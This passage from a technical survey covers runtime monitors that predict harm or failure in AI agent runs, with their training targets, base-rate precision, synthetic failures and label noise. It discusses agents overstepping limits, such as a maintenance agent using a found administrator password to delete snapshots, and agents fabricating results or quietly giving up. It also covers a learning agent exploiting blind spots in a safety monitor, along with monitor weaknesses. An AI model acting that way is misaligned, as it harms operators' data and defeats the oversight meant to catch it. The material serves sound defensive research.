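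and the same holds for the steps that follow them. The resulting machines had between 5 and 32 states on average and kept about 91% of the recurrent network's AUPRC. A person can follow such a path far more easily than the numbers inside a network.

When harm is rare, however, this rule can remove the state that matters most. The maintenance logs contain 10,000 starts and 200 credentials, so the permitted difference is about 0.11. The actual difference in risk is 0.098, so the rule would merge the credential with the start of an ordinary run. The operator would need about 12,500 runs to keep the two states separate.

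### Reading a second model's internal activity

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) passes the record of an agent's run through a second language model, the observer, and reads the observer's hidden states, the numbers in one of its inner layers, at each of the agent's actions. Hidden states reflect meaning as well as wording, so they should make similar dangers easier to recognise than word counts do, which don't show that a password and an access key are related. TRACES predicts harm and learns from labels for whole runs.

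The monitor condenses each hidden state to 256 numbers and measures how well it matches eight learned patterns. A recurrent network then takes as input the hidden state, the pattern scores and the change since the previous step. Some patterns have a recognisable meaning. One responds to agents that continue their analysis after a tool has returned irrelevant pages, and 97% of the steps that matched it best came from harmful runs. For the pattern that responds to the use of credentials, the figure was only 57%, barely above the 50% of runs in the whole dataset that were harmful, so the maintenance agent's operator could not rely on that pattern alone.

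The training target is 0 at every step of a safe run and 1 at every step of a harmful one, but the steps of harmful runs get different weights. With *T* steps in the run, the weight at step *t* is

$$w_t = \left[\frac{t/T - \rho}{1 - \rho}\right]_+^{\gamma}$$

where ρ sets when the weight begins to rise from 0 and γ how sharply it rises. Li and colleagues reason that early steps contain little evidence of the harm to come. Two further terms train the last score toward the label and push the later scores in a harmful run above the earlier ones.

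These weights change what the score means. If a prefix has a true risk of *p* and harmful runs count *w* times as much as safe ones at that step, the best-fitting score is

$$q = \frac{pw}{pw + 1 - p}$$

Suppose all runs have ten steps and the weight rises linearly from the first step. After scaling the weights to average 1, as TRACES does, *w* is 0.18 at the first step and 1.82 at the last. Leaving aside the two further terms, a prefix with a true risk of 0.1 would then score 0.02 at the first step and 0.17 at the last, so the score would rise during the run even if the danger stayed the same.

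Li and colleagues tested the alternative of copying the label to every prefix with equal weight. The test used 200 runs from ATBench, a set of tool-use runs of which about half are harmful. Their percentages imply these counts for alarms raised before the end of the run:

| Training | Harmful runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TRACES | 41 of 99 | 13 of 101 |
| Label copied with equal weight | 86 of 99 | 66 of 101 |

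The TRACES paper concludes that copying a run's final label to every prefix causes too many alarms. But the threshold may explain most of the difference, because the two methods are much closer in how well they rank unfinished runs. Averaged over prefixes of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the run, the AUC is 0.78 for TRACES and 0.74 for the copied label. The copied label is also the Monte Carlo target, so the model that fits it best outputs the true risk of harm given the prefix. When half of all runs are harmful, that risk is about 0.5 before the agent has done anything, so a threshold near 0.5 sets off alarms immediately. If 1 in 500 runs were harmful, the starting score would be 0.002.

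TRACES ranks unfinished runs better than competing monitors do. Its average AUC on ATBench was 0.82 with the better of two observers, compared with 0.63 for the best competitor, a language model fine-tuned to judge agent runs. However, that competitor raised an early alarm on 55% of the harmful runs, compared with 47% for TRACES with the same observer.

TRACES transfers only partly to new data. On a set of security cases from another benchmark, its average AUC was 0.97 after training on that set but 0.70 after training on ATBench. Lin and colleagues found a sharper drop when they compared TRACES with their own monitor, DreamGuard. After they trained both on runs from the SafetyDrift study, TRACES flagged 16% of the harmful runs and 22% of the safe ones on a benchmark of attacks against agents. Although they were testing a competitor, their result is still a reason to test such a monitor on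 a new kind of task before using it there.

### Predicting what an action will lead to

DreamGuard also predicts harm, but it needs a label for each step. Lin and colleagues used a language model to propose which steps were hazardous and had two people independently check the proposals. Even careful reviewers can disagree about which step was decisive.

The monitor uses a frozen language model to turn the text of each step into numbers, and a recurrent network keeps a fixed-size summary. When the agent proposes an action, a world model (a network trained to predict how a situation will develop) predicts the summary after that action. It predicts a numerical representation of the next observation rather than writing the observation out. Two small networks then compute the hazard and prefix scores from the predicted summary, and the monitor combines the hazard score with two running averages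 of the prefix score.

The world model predicts only one step ahead, and the longer-range warning comes from the hand-set decay of the prefix target. ProbGuard's Markov model, by contrast, calculates the chance of eventually reaching harm.

On held-out SafetyDrift runs, DreamGuard had a recall of 96.3% and a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. It intervened before the hazardous action in 96.3% of harmful runs, by 3.6 steps on average. But the test was probably small. Every false-alarm rate that Lin and colleagues report for this benchmark is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that there were 27 safe runs and that DreamGuard raised one false alarm. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%.

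With the same thresholds, recall on three other benchmarks was between 74% and 77%, and the false-alarm rate rose to 10%, 14% and 29%. On the benchmark of data leaks and credential abuse, DreamGuard intervened before the hazard in only 35% of harmful runs. TRACES did so in 48%, but it also flagged 36% of the safe runs.

The world model seems to help mainly by preventing false alarms. When Lin and colleagues skipped the stage that trains it to predict the next observation, recall on that benchmark rose to 100%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 92%. This training stage needs no harm labels, so an operator with plenty of logs but few recorded harms could still do it.

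Other monitors have a language model describe the likely consequences of an action in words and then judge that description. Lin and colleagues tested one of these, SafePred, which took 7 to 19 seconds per action, compared with about 0.025 seconds for DreamGuard. On SafetyDrift, SafePred flagged 37% of harmful runs and 44% of safe ones. They argue that a prediction made without regard to risk can leave out the detail needed to judge the action. For example, if the description of moving an internal file doesn't mention that others can read the new folder, the judgment can't take that into account.

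### How the training targets compare with TD

The targets are easiest to compare on one run. Suppose every maintenance run has six steps, a stray credential always turns up on step 2, and a deletion can happen only on step 6. In a run that ends in deletion, the targets are:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 (credential) | Step 5 | Step 6 (deletion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard, no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
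| PrefixGuard, 3 steps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| TRACES | 1, low weight | 1, low weight | 1, high weight | 1, high weight |
| DreamGuard's prefix score, ρ = 4 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| ProbGuard (calculated risk) | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| TD, with correct later estimates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

With no limit on the horizon, PrefixGuard copies a run's final label to every prefix, and TRACES does the same with changing weights. DreamGuard sets the decay by hand. ProbGuard has no target for a single run because it calculates risk from the transitions in all runs.

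If a run takes the credential but ends safely, the copied label and DreamGuard's target are both 0 at every step. The TD target stays at 0.1 until step 4 and drops to 0 only when the run ends without a deletion. At step 1, the TD target is 0.1 whether or not the agent later deletes anything, so the chance outcome of one run doesn't affect the estimate at that step.

Averaged over all runs in which the agent finds the password, the copied label and the TD target both give the correct risk of 0.1. DreamGuard's target averages 0.047, and PrefixGuard's three-step target averages 0. To get a warning when the agent finds the password, an operator would therefore have to train PrefixGuard with a longer horizon, although a short one makes the later alarms easier to learn.

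None of these four monitors uses TD learning. ProbGuard gets the same pooling by calculation, but only for states that an expert has defined. TD requires a score at every step and a known outcome at the end, and the networks in PrefixGuard and TRACES already have both. Their developers could replace the copied label with a frozen network's estimate at the next step, as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues do for robots. For PrefixGuard with a limited horizon, they would also need a separate estimate for each number of steps remaining. It is not yet known whether this would reduce the number of labelled failures needed for language-model agents, since the evidence for TD in neural monitors comes from robots and hospital patients.

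### Common failures in the tests, rare harm in deployment

Bad outcomes were common in the tests of all four monitors. Task failures made up 34% to 78% of the runs in PrefixGuard's benchmarks. Harmful runs made up about 41% of ProbGuard's household test and 50% of ATBench. DreamGuard's reported scores imply that roughly half of the SafetyDrift test runs were harmful.

The table below shows how precision would change at the maintenance agent's rate of 1 bad run in 500 if recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same. The TRACES row counts only alarms before the end of the run.

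| Monitor and test | Predicts | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard, TerminalBench, 3 steps | Task failure | 96% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| PrefixGuard, WebArena, no limit | Task failure | 66% | 9.1% | 1.4% |
| TRACES, ATBench | Harm | 41% | 13% | 0.6% |
| DreamGuard, SafetyDrift | Harm | 96% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| DreamGuard, AgentDojo (attacks through tool outputs) | Harm | 77% | 29% | 0.5% |

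Even the best of these would produce about 19 false alarms for every true one. The crude credential alarm does better, with 9 false alarms for every true one (a precision of 10%), but only because its designer already knew what to look for.

PrefixGuard and TRACES also had far more failures to learn from than the 20 deletions in the maintenance logs. PrefixGuard trained on about 16,000 failed runs from TerminalBench, and TRACES on about 300 harmful runs from ATBench. ProbGuard had fewer, about 12 unsafe runs per household task, but these were among only 30 runs, while the 20 deletions were among 10,000.

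## Training with few labelled failures

The log of a new agent, or of a single task type, may contain no examples of harm. The agent's operator then has to decide how reassuring that is and what else a monitor could learn from.

### What an empty record can show

If each run independently ends in harm with probability *p*, the chance of *N* safe runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The usual upper limit on *p*, at 95% confidence, is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

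$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 1,000 safe runs the limit is about 0.3%. The maintenance agent's true rate is 0.2%, so 1,000 certificate renewals without a deletion don't rule out a rate that high. Ruling it out would take about 1,500 safe runs, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. The limit applies only to the agent and the mix of tasks that produced the log, so the count starts again when the operator updates the agent.

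### Discarding safe runs

Now suppose the operator has all 10,000 runs, including the 20 deletions, and trains a classifier to output the probability of harm. Many classifiers raise an alarm at a score of 0.5. The highest risk before a deletion is 0.1, so even a classifier that output the exact risk would not raise an alarm in time. The operator can fix this by lowering the threshold.

The effect on training is harder to fix. Neural networks learn from small batches of examples, and a random batch of 100 runs contains no deletion 82% of the time. Those batches can only lower the scores. Scoring every run at about 0.002 already removes most of the error, so the network may take a long time to learn what distinguishes the harmful runs.

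A common remedy is to keep every harmful run but only a random share *b* of the safe ones. With *b* at 0.01, about 100 safe runs remain beside the 20 harmful ones. This inflates the scores. Of the runs that pass through a prefix with risk *p*, a share *p* ends in harm and stays in the data, while a share 1 − *p* ends safely and shrinks to *b*(1 − *p*). The best-fitting score is therefore

$$q = \frac{p}{p + b(1-p)}$$

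and solving for *p* gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{bq}{bq - q + 1}$$

| Prefix | True risk | Trained score with *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a maintenance run | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| A prefix with a risk of 1% | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Agent holds the credential | 0.1 | 0.92 |

As with the balanced batches for intrinsic fear, the ranking doesn't change, so only an operator who reads the scores as probabilities needs the correction. High scores need careful interpretation because a small difference in score can greatly change the corrected risk. If the network gives the credential 0.98 instead of 0.92, the corrected risk rises from 0.1 to 0.33.

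Discarding safe runs also throws away evidence. Of the 180 safe runs with a credential, only about two survive, and roughly one time in six none does. When none survives, the credential appears only in harmful runs, so the classifier scores it close to 1, and no correction can repair that. The operator can avoid this by keeping all the runs and counting each harmful one 100 times as heavily. The weights inflate the scores in the same way, so the same correction applies. Discarding mainly saves computing time. With either method, the monitor still has only 20 deletions to learn from, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

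### Successful runs as the only teacher

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a robot monitor that needs no examples of failure. The robot's controller plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so each plan overlaps with the next. Sentinel samples many plans each time and measures how much the old and new ones differ where they overlap. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

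Sentinel sets its threshold using successful runs. If 5% of them would exceed it, a new successful run of the same kind should set off a false alarm about 5% of the time. Having few runs to calibrate on limits how low a false-alarm rate Sentinel can guarantee. A new success has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten earlier ones, so ten runs can't guarantee a rate below 9%. The maintenance agent's operator has thousands of safe runs and could guarantee a much lower rate.

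A robot can make consistent plans while doing the wrong thing, and the consistency check can miss these failures. Agia and colleagues therefore added a second detector, which uses GPT-4o to judge from video of the run whether the task is progressing. They tested both detectors on a real robot pushing a chair, with 10 successful and 10 failed runs. The consistency check caught 8 of the 10 failures and the video check caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm.

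Monitors trained only on successful runs can easily mistake unfamiliar situations for dangerous ones. In a simulated test with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the robot closed the box in 41% of runs. Detectors that compared the robot's observations with those from earlier successes flagged all of these successful runs as failures. The consistency check flagged about 7% of them.

Agia and colleagues can't guarantee how many failures Sentinel will catch, because a guarantee would require examples of failure. They also designed it to detect failures as they happen rather than beforehand. The maintenance agent poses a further difficulty because its harmful runs can also count as task successes. An agent that planned all along to use the stray password would also pass a consistency check. Advani's Trajectory Guard later applied success-only training to language-model agents, and it too detects odd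 steps more reliably than harmful ones.

### Moments when a person took over

A supervisor who takes control of a robot usually does so before anything breaks. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) used the states just before each takeover as examples of failure. Its monitor extends Sirius, an earlier system in which people and robots share the work. A learned model of the robot's surroundings predicts 200 continuations, each ten steps long, and a classifier trained on the takeovers flags those that look like failures. The monitor requests human help when at least five of the last ten states look like failures, or when the predicted states differ too much from the original demonstrations.

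Liu, Dass and colleagues compared the monitor with ThriftyDAgger, which learns risk from real failures. They kept the number of human interventions similar. After three rounds of deployment and retraining, robot and supervisor together completed these shares of their tasks:

| Task | Sirius monitor | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% |
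| Coffee pod packing (real robot) | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real robot) | 82.9% | 70.0% |

The monitor's flags matched the supervisors' judgments of which steps were dangerous only modestly. Of the steps that either flagged, both flagged 21% to 32%, depending on the task, compared with 8% to 20% for the best competing method. Only one person supervised each task, so the monitor may have learned that person's habits. The method also needs a first round in which somebody watches everything.

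A score trained on takeovers estimates the chance that a person would step in, which can differ greatly from the chance of harm. If a supervisor took over whenever the maintenance agent found a stray credential, the operator would have 200 positive examples instead of 20, but the monitor would learn to score a stray credential at 1, ten times its actual risk.

Later work has made more use of the takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward so that reinforcement learning can lower the value of the steps that led to it. Most of these systems still rely on a person to watch the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* gives that job to a second learning agent and keeps the person as a backup.

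### Blocked actions

A person can also veto single actions. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a game-playing agent and blocked every catastrophic move before the game carried it out. A classifier called the Blocker learned from these decisions and then replaced the person. After about four hours of human oversight, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, though the catastrophes were simple ones, such as moving the Pong paddle too close to the bottom of the screen.

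Road Runner was harder. An early Blocker worked until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then learned to gain points by dying in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Their agent was still learning, so it could search for gaps in the monitor. A fixed agent puts less of this pressure on its monitor, but the monitor still has gaps.

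The Blocker estimates the hazard of one action rather than the prefix risk, so it isn't specific to one agent. In Pong, it stopped every catastrophe attempted by agents that weren't in its training data, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. However, it works only for harms that are still avoidable at the last moment.

Human time is the main obstacle. Saunders and colleagues calculate it as

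$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time per observation, ρ the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and *N*<sub>cat</sub> the number of attempts the classifier needs. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days. The maintenance agent would need 60,000 runs to attempt 120 deletions, and at a minute per run somebody would have to watch for 1,000 hours.

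### Near misses

A blocked attempt is a near miss, an event that could have led to harm but didn't. Near misses can also happen without anyone intervening. In the maintenance logs, 180 runs reach the stray credential and end safely, which is nine such runs for every deletion.

An operator can use them as an intermediate target by training one model to predict the credential and another to predict deletion after it. Multiplying the two models' estimates gives the risk at an earlier step. TD learning does this pooling automatically.

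The steps before the credential should get a target of 0.1 in all 200 runs, including the ones that ended in deletion. An operator could easily count the harm twice by giving those steps a target of 1 in the 20 harmful runs and 0.1 only in the 180 near misses. The average target would then be (180 × 0.1 + 20 × 1)/200, or 0.19, which is nearly double the true risk.

Near misses also make an empty record more informative. If 1,000 runs of a new task type contain no stray credential, one probably appears in fewer than 0.3% of runs. If each stray credential has a 10% chance of leading to a deletion, the rate of harm is probably below 0.03%. This limit is ten times lower than the one from counting deletions alone.

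This works only if every deletion happens in a run where the agent finds the credential, and 10% of those runs still end in deletion. Suppose an update makes the agent search configuration files more often but also makes it more likely to report the passwords it finds. The agent now finds the credential in 4% of runs, up from 2%, and 2% of those runs end in deletion. Deletions have fallen from 0.2% to 0.08% of all runs, but a monitor that still assumed 10% would estimate that they had doubled to 0.4%.

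### Made-up failures

Language models can generate any number of example failures. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took successful agent runs and inserted an error at a chosen step, such as a wrong tool, a pointless loop or a flawed piece of reasoning. A language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the agent had made that error. Because the position of the error is known in advance, nobody has to label the runs by hand. This method produced 63,484 runs, half of them with an error. People who reviewed 500 runs agreed with the recorded position in 94.5% of cases.

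Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on these runs. Training raised its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs) from 70% to 82%. The trained model also identified the faulty step and what was wrong with it in 54% of cases, while none of the untrained models they tried exceeded 10%. A version trained without any household-robot tasks detected errors in those tasks almost as well as one trained on them (a macro-F1 of 83% against 84%), but it identified the faulty step less often (38% against 53%).

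These scores may overstate how well the monitor works. A language model writes everything after the error in a faulty run, while the normal runs keep their original text. A monitor could therefore score well partly by detecting the change of author, and the test on household tasks wouldn't reveal this because its faulty runs were made the same way. The inserted errors also aren't harms. Two of the three categories are wasted steps and carrying on when the agent should have stopped, which would waste some of the maintenance agent's computing time but usually wouldn't lose its operator any data.

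*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of authorship by using the same language model to write the safe and unsafe runs. The model writes a run with exactly one unsafe action, then keeps everything before that action and rewrites the rest in two safe versions. In the first, the agent refuses, and in the second, it notices the danger and finds a safe way to continue. A fourth run uses the same tools for a harmless task. For the maintenance log, the first three runs would share lines 1 to 4. On line 5, the agent would delete the snapshots as backup_admin in the unsafe run, stop and report the missing permission in the first safe version, and ask the server's owner for access in the second. A monitor trained on these runs can't tell which are safe from the tools or the earlier steps.

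The generator produced 10,815 records, and training used 7,000 examples, half of them unsafe. Despite this balance, the monitor flagged too many safe examples after the first training stage, judging 91% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69% of safe ones. A second stage gave more weight to whichever kind the monitor was getting wrong more often, and accuracy changed to 86% on unsafe examples and 78% on safe ones. As a live guard on the AgentDojo benchmark, StepGuard cut the share of successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

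Matched versions teach a monitor to judge an action, but they help little with early warning. The shared steps lead to harm in one version out of three because Zheng and colleagues built the data that way, so the data doesn't show how often a real agent would choose the harmful version. StepGuard can therefore learn to flag the delete command on line 5, but it can't learn that reading the password on line 4 carries a 10% risk.

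### Do the substitutes resemble real harms?

All of these methods work only if what a monitor learns from a substitute helps it recognise the harms that eventually occur. There are reasons to doubt that it will, particularly when the substitutes are made-up failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the faults in 95 published failures of systems of cooperating agents. Most faults entered early, often before the step that human reviewers had called decisive. TrajAD, by design, places most of its errors in the middle of a run, so a monitor trained on it gets few examples of an agent forming a mistaken belief on its second step and acting on it much later.

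*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that the exact content of an error, such as a genuine permission refusal or a truncated query result, affects whether an agent admits failure or invents an answer. A generic error message might therefore produce the wrong behaviour for the monitor to learn from.

Few studies develop a monitor on artificial failures and then test it on natural ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) is one that does. Its learned monitors caught one of three natural fabrications, and without recalibration they ranked natural failures no better than chance. The ranking result is more worrying than the low catch rate, because with only three fabrications the true recall could be almost anything between 1% and 90%. A simple check of whether the agent had completed its work caught all seven runs in which the agent had quietly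 given up.

Dubey also tried a fixed rule that checks whether each tool's output has a form the tool can return. The rule flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, so its false-alarm rate is below about 0.16% by the formula for empty records. It caught 46% of the corrupted outputs he had inserted. An operator who knows what a particular fault looks like may do better with such a rule than with a trained monitor.

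The evidence for StepGuard is more encouraging and shows that learning from made-up failures can carry over to some new cases. Zheng and colleagues checked 100 recorded runs from an NVIDIA dataset by hand and compared their verdicts with the trained monitor's. StepGuard was right about 44 of the 50 unsafe runs and 38 of the 50 safe ones, or 82% overall, close to its average on the benchmarks. In a separate test, a version trained on two sources of danger reached 75% accuracy on six others, compared with 77% for a version trained on all eight.

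However, in 63% of the generated records, the danger comes from instructions that an attacker has hidden in something the agent reads. The maintenance agent finds a password and uses it without any attacker being involved. If the results on the NVIDIA runs did hold for this agent, StepGuard would flag 88% of harmful runs and 24% of safe ones, and only about 0.7% of its alarms would concern a deletion. The false-alarm rate would probably be below 24%, since half of the safe NVIDIA runs contained an attack that the agent had resisted.

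An operator with a few real failures must choose whether to train or test on them. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) shows how to get more training data from each failure. Its method finds the first serious error that the agent never corrected, then treats prefixes of the run that end before that error as sound and later ones as already on the way to failure. But if the operator has thousands of substitutes to train on, the 20 real deletions are probably more useful for testing. A monitor that caught 16 of them would have a recall somewhere between 56% and 94%. That range is wide, but testing only on invented failures can't give a range for recall on real ones.

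## Labels that are uncertain or misplaced

Twenty real deletions make a useful test only if the labels on them, and on the 9,980 safe runs, are correct. Even for deletions, a reviewer could be unsure about four things in the maintenance agent's log, where the agent reads an administrator's password on line 4 and deletes 212 snapshots on line 5:

- Did anyone permit it? The server's owner may have agreed by phone that the production snapshots could go, which would make line 5 ordinary work.
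- Which step was decisive? One reviewer may choose line 4, where the agent obtained the password, and another line 5, where it used it.
- Does the log contain the evidence? If it records the command but not which snapshots disappeared, nobody can tell whether any of them belonged to production.
- Has the harm appeared yet? The loss may go unnoticed until a disk fails and somebody looks for a backup.

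A second reviewer can catch a careless reading of line 5, but adding more reviewers can't reveal a phone call that the log doesn't mention.

### Fifty wrong labels

Suppose reviewers label all 10,000 runs and find all 20 deletions, but wrongly mark 0.5% of the safe runs as harmful. That is about 50 runs, so the operator has 70 positive labels, of which some 71% are wrong. If a share *p* of runs is harmful and reviewers wrongly mark a share *f* of the safe ones, the share of positive labels that are wrong is

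$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + p}$$

About half the positive labels are wrong when *f*, the share of harmless runs labelled harmful, is about as large as *p*, the share of runs that are harmful, which here is 0.2%. When *f* is 2%, ten in eleven are wrong. An error rate of 0.5% matters much less for harmful runs than for harmless ones, since missing 0.5% of 20 deletions would lose a tenth of a run on average.

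These mistakes can also make a good monitor look bad in a test. The crude credential alarm catches every deletion. If the 50 false labels fall at random, about one lands on a run with a stray credential and 49 on runs without one, so the alarm seems to catch only 21 of 70 harmful runs. Its measured recall is then 30% instead of 100%, while its measured precision hardly changes, at 10.5%. An operator who trusted the labels might replace the alarm even though it misses no deletions, and might search for a pattern in 49 runs that were mislabelled at random.

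### What TD learning does with a wrong label

Random mistakes shift the estimates without changing their order. If reviewers also mark a share *m* of harmful runs as safe, and neither kind of mistake depends on what happened in the run, both TD and Monte Carlo learning settle on average on

$$\tilde V(h) = f + (1 - f - m)\,V(h)$$

If *f* is 0.5% and *m* is 0, the credential's estimate rises from 0.1 to about 0.105, while the estimate at the start more than triples, from 0.002 to 0.007. An operator who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true risk.

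TD has the advantage of averaging labelling mistakes over all runs that share a state. For one task type with 1,000 runs, Monte Carlo learning estimates 0.007 with a typical error of 0.0026, because the number of false labels varies by chance. TD's typical error is about 0.0009 if all ten task types share the states "holds a credential" and "finished without one". Neither method removes the shift that false labels cause in the estimate.

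Systematic mistakes are worse. Suppose the person who reviews certificate renewals marks every run with a stray credential as harmful, whether or not the agent deleted anything. This adds 18 false labels, all in one task type:

| Start of a run | True risk | Monte Carlo estimate | TD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate renewal | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.0038 |
| Each of the other nine types | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0038 |

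TD raises the credential's value to 0.19 (38/200) and carries it back to the earlier steps of every task type. This makes the error smaller for certificate runs but spreads it to the nine other task types, whose labels are all correct. More logs labelled in the same way don't help. The operator can find the cause by comparing outcomes after the credential across task types, since all 20 certificate runs with a credential are labelled harmful, compared with an average of 2 in 20 for the other types.

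A dispute over the decisive step affects TD less, because TD needs only the run's outcome. It can still go wrong if the operator treats the disputed step as the end of the run. Suppose reviewers place the harm at line 4 and the operator cuts off the 20 harmful runs there. The credential keeps its value of 0.1, but every later step now appears only in safe runs and gets a value of 0. The score would fall just before a deletion.

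### Authorised work that looks like an attack

Snowflake, a cloud data company, reviewed 610 sessions of its own staff and agents that its detector had flagged as dangerous. Reviewers looked at the original request, the agent's actions, any evidence of permission and the result.

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
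| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The detector's precision on these sessions was thus between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how the 28 open cases turn out. Most of the flags were for work such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, which uses the same commands as an attack. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context. Using the flags as training labels would have taught the next monitor to classify security engineers' work as attacks.

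Snowflake is reporting on its own deployment, and it warns that the figures do not measure production accuracy. The review covered only sessions the detector selected, so it can't show how many harms the detector missed.

A later version of Snowflake's post leaves out the review of 610 sessions, so it neither confirms nor corrects those counts. It describes two other trials of the detector, which now also covers agents exceeding their instructions. The first involved about 6,000 sessions by people doing authorised security testing. The detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it took the permitted scope of their tests into account. The absence of alerts is a good result only if no tester exceeded that scope.

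The other trial covered about 12,000 runs by engineering staff. The detector flagged three people. In the one real case, an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two cases were software development that resembled a network scan. Three language models also read every run, including those the detector had not flagged, and people reviewed the cases on which the models disagreed. This can uncover harms the detector missed, unless all three models miss them too.

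Snowflake now reports flagging fewer than 0.2% of about 18,000 runs a day, or at most about 36. It doesn't report how many of these flags are correct, and we can't estimate that from the earlier precision because the detector has since changed.

### Disagreement over the decisive step

Reviewers who agree that a run went wrong may still disagree about where. Simple percentages overstate their agreement, because two people who find most things acceptable will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

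$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people agreed on 86.8% of decisions about which kinds of error a run contained. Chance alone would have produced about 75%, so kappa was only 0.47.

For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked the critical step in each failed run. Their agreement (multi-rater kappa) was 0.91 on customer-service tasks and 0.67 on long coding tasks. The coding figure excludes the 24 of 110 runs on which no two people chose the same step. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 between two people who labelled failed coding runs, but both started from the same language model's draft, which may have made their labels more alike. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two language models separately labelled the type of failure, and their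 kappa was only 0.23 to 0.64. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models looked for the root cause of 1,496 failed runs and all agreed on about half of them.

Even perfect agreement on a step wouldn't prove that the step mattered. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether steps mattered by restarting a coding agent from points within its own failed runs. They restored the files and messages from after a given step, let the agent continue many times, and counted how often it succeeded. A drop in this success rate is a rise in the risk of task failure, and the TD error measures that rise when the values are correct.

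Four language models named 162 steps as the first mistake in 47 failed runs. At 107 of those steps, or 66%, the agent's success rate didn't fall. Only 7 labels were in the interval where it fell most, and 43 came after the chance of success was already below 15%. A human reviewer did little better in a small sample, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. The 66% may be somewhat too high, because most comparisons used as few as 16 restarts on each side. If the success rate is near one half, a true drop of 0.1 would be missed about a third of the time.

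Restarting the agent finds the decisive step better than asking a judge does, but it took an average of 331 restarts per run and requires an environment that the operator can restore exactly. Rare harm requires many more restarts. Measuring the credential's risk of 0.1 with a typical error of 0.01 would take 900 restarts from that step alone.

### Monitors trained on a chosen step

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to raise an alarm at the decisive error, which they define as the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Their corpus contains 2,272 runs by teams of agents, of which 1,158 were sound and 1,114 failed. The tasks are mathematics, coding, and a mixed group of mostly research questions. They call the failures "unsafe", but they mean task failure rather than harm.

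Most of the mathematics and coding failures contain an error that Zhang and colleagues inserted, so its position is known. Most failures in the mixed group occurred naturally, and the researchers used a vote among GPT-5.4 calls to decide where they began. Five calls proposed candidate steps, and three more checked each candidate. A step could become the label only if at least two of the three checks found that it existed, contained a substantial error, caused the failure and was the earliest step to do so. Because every call went to the same model, the vote is closer to repeated opinions from one judge than to agreement among several.

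The monitor learns from pairs of prefixes that differ by one turn. It should let the run continue just before the decisive error and raise an alarm just after it. If a label is one step late, the monitor learns to let the error pass.

On 332 test runs, the monitor raised false alarms on 4 of 169 sound runs, or 2.4%, compared with 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the general-purpose models. The reported scores imply that it flagged 125 of the 163 failed runs and picked the labelled step in 97 of them. In 21 of the other 28, it was off by one step. In one of these runs, the question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The lead agent answered "Yes" without looking anything up, then repeated the answer on its next turn. The labelled step is the repetition, but the monitor picked the first answer, which arguably fits the definition better.

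The monitor's F1 score for identifying the exact step was 77% in mathematics and 79% in coding, but only 49% in the mixed group, where most of the labels came from the vote. The mixed tasks may be harder, but inaccurate labels would also lower the score.

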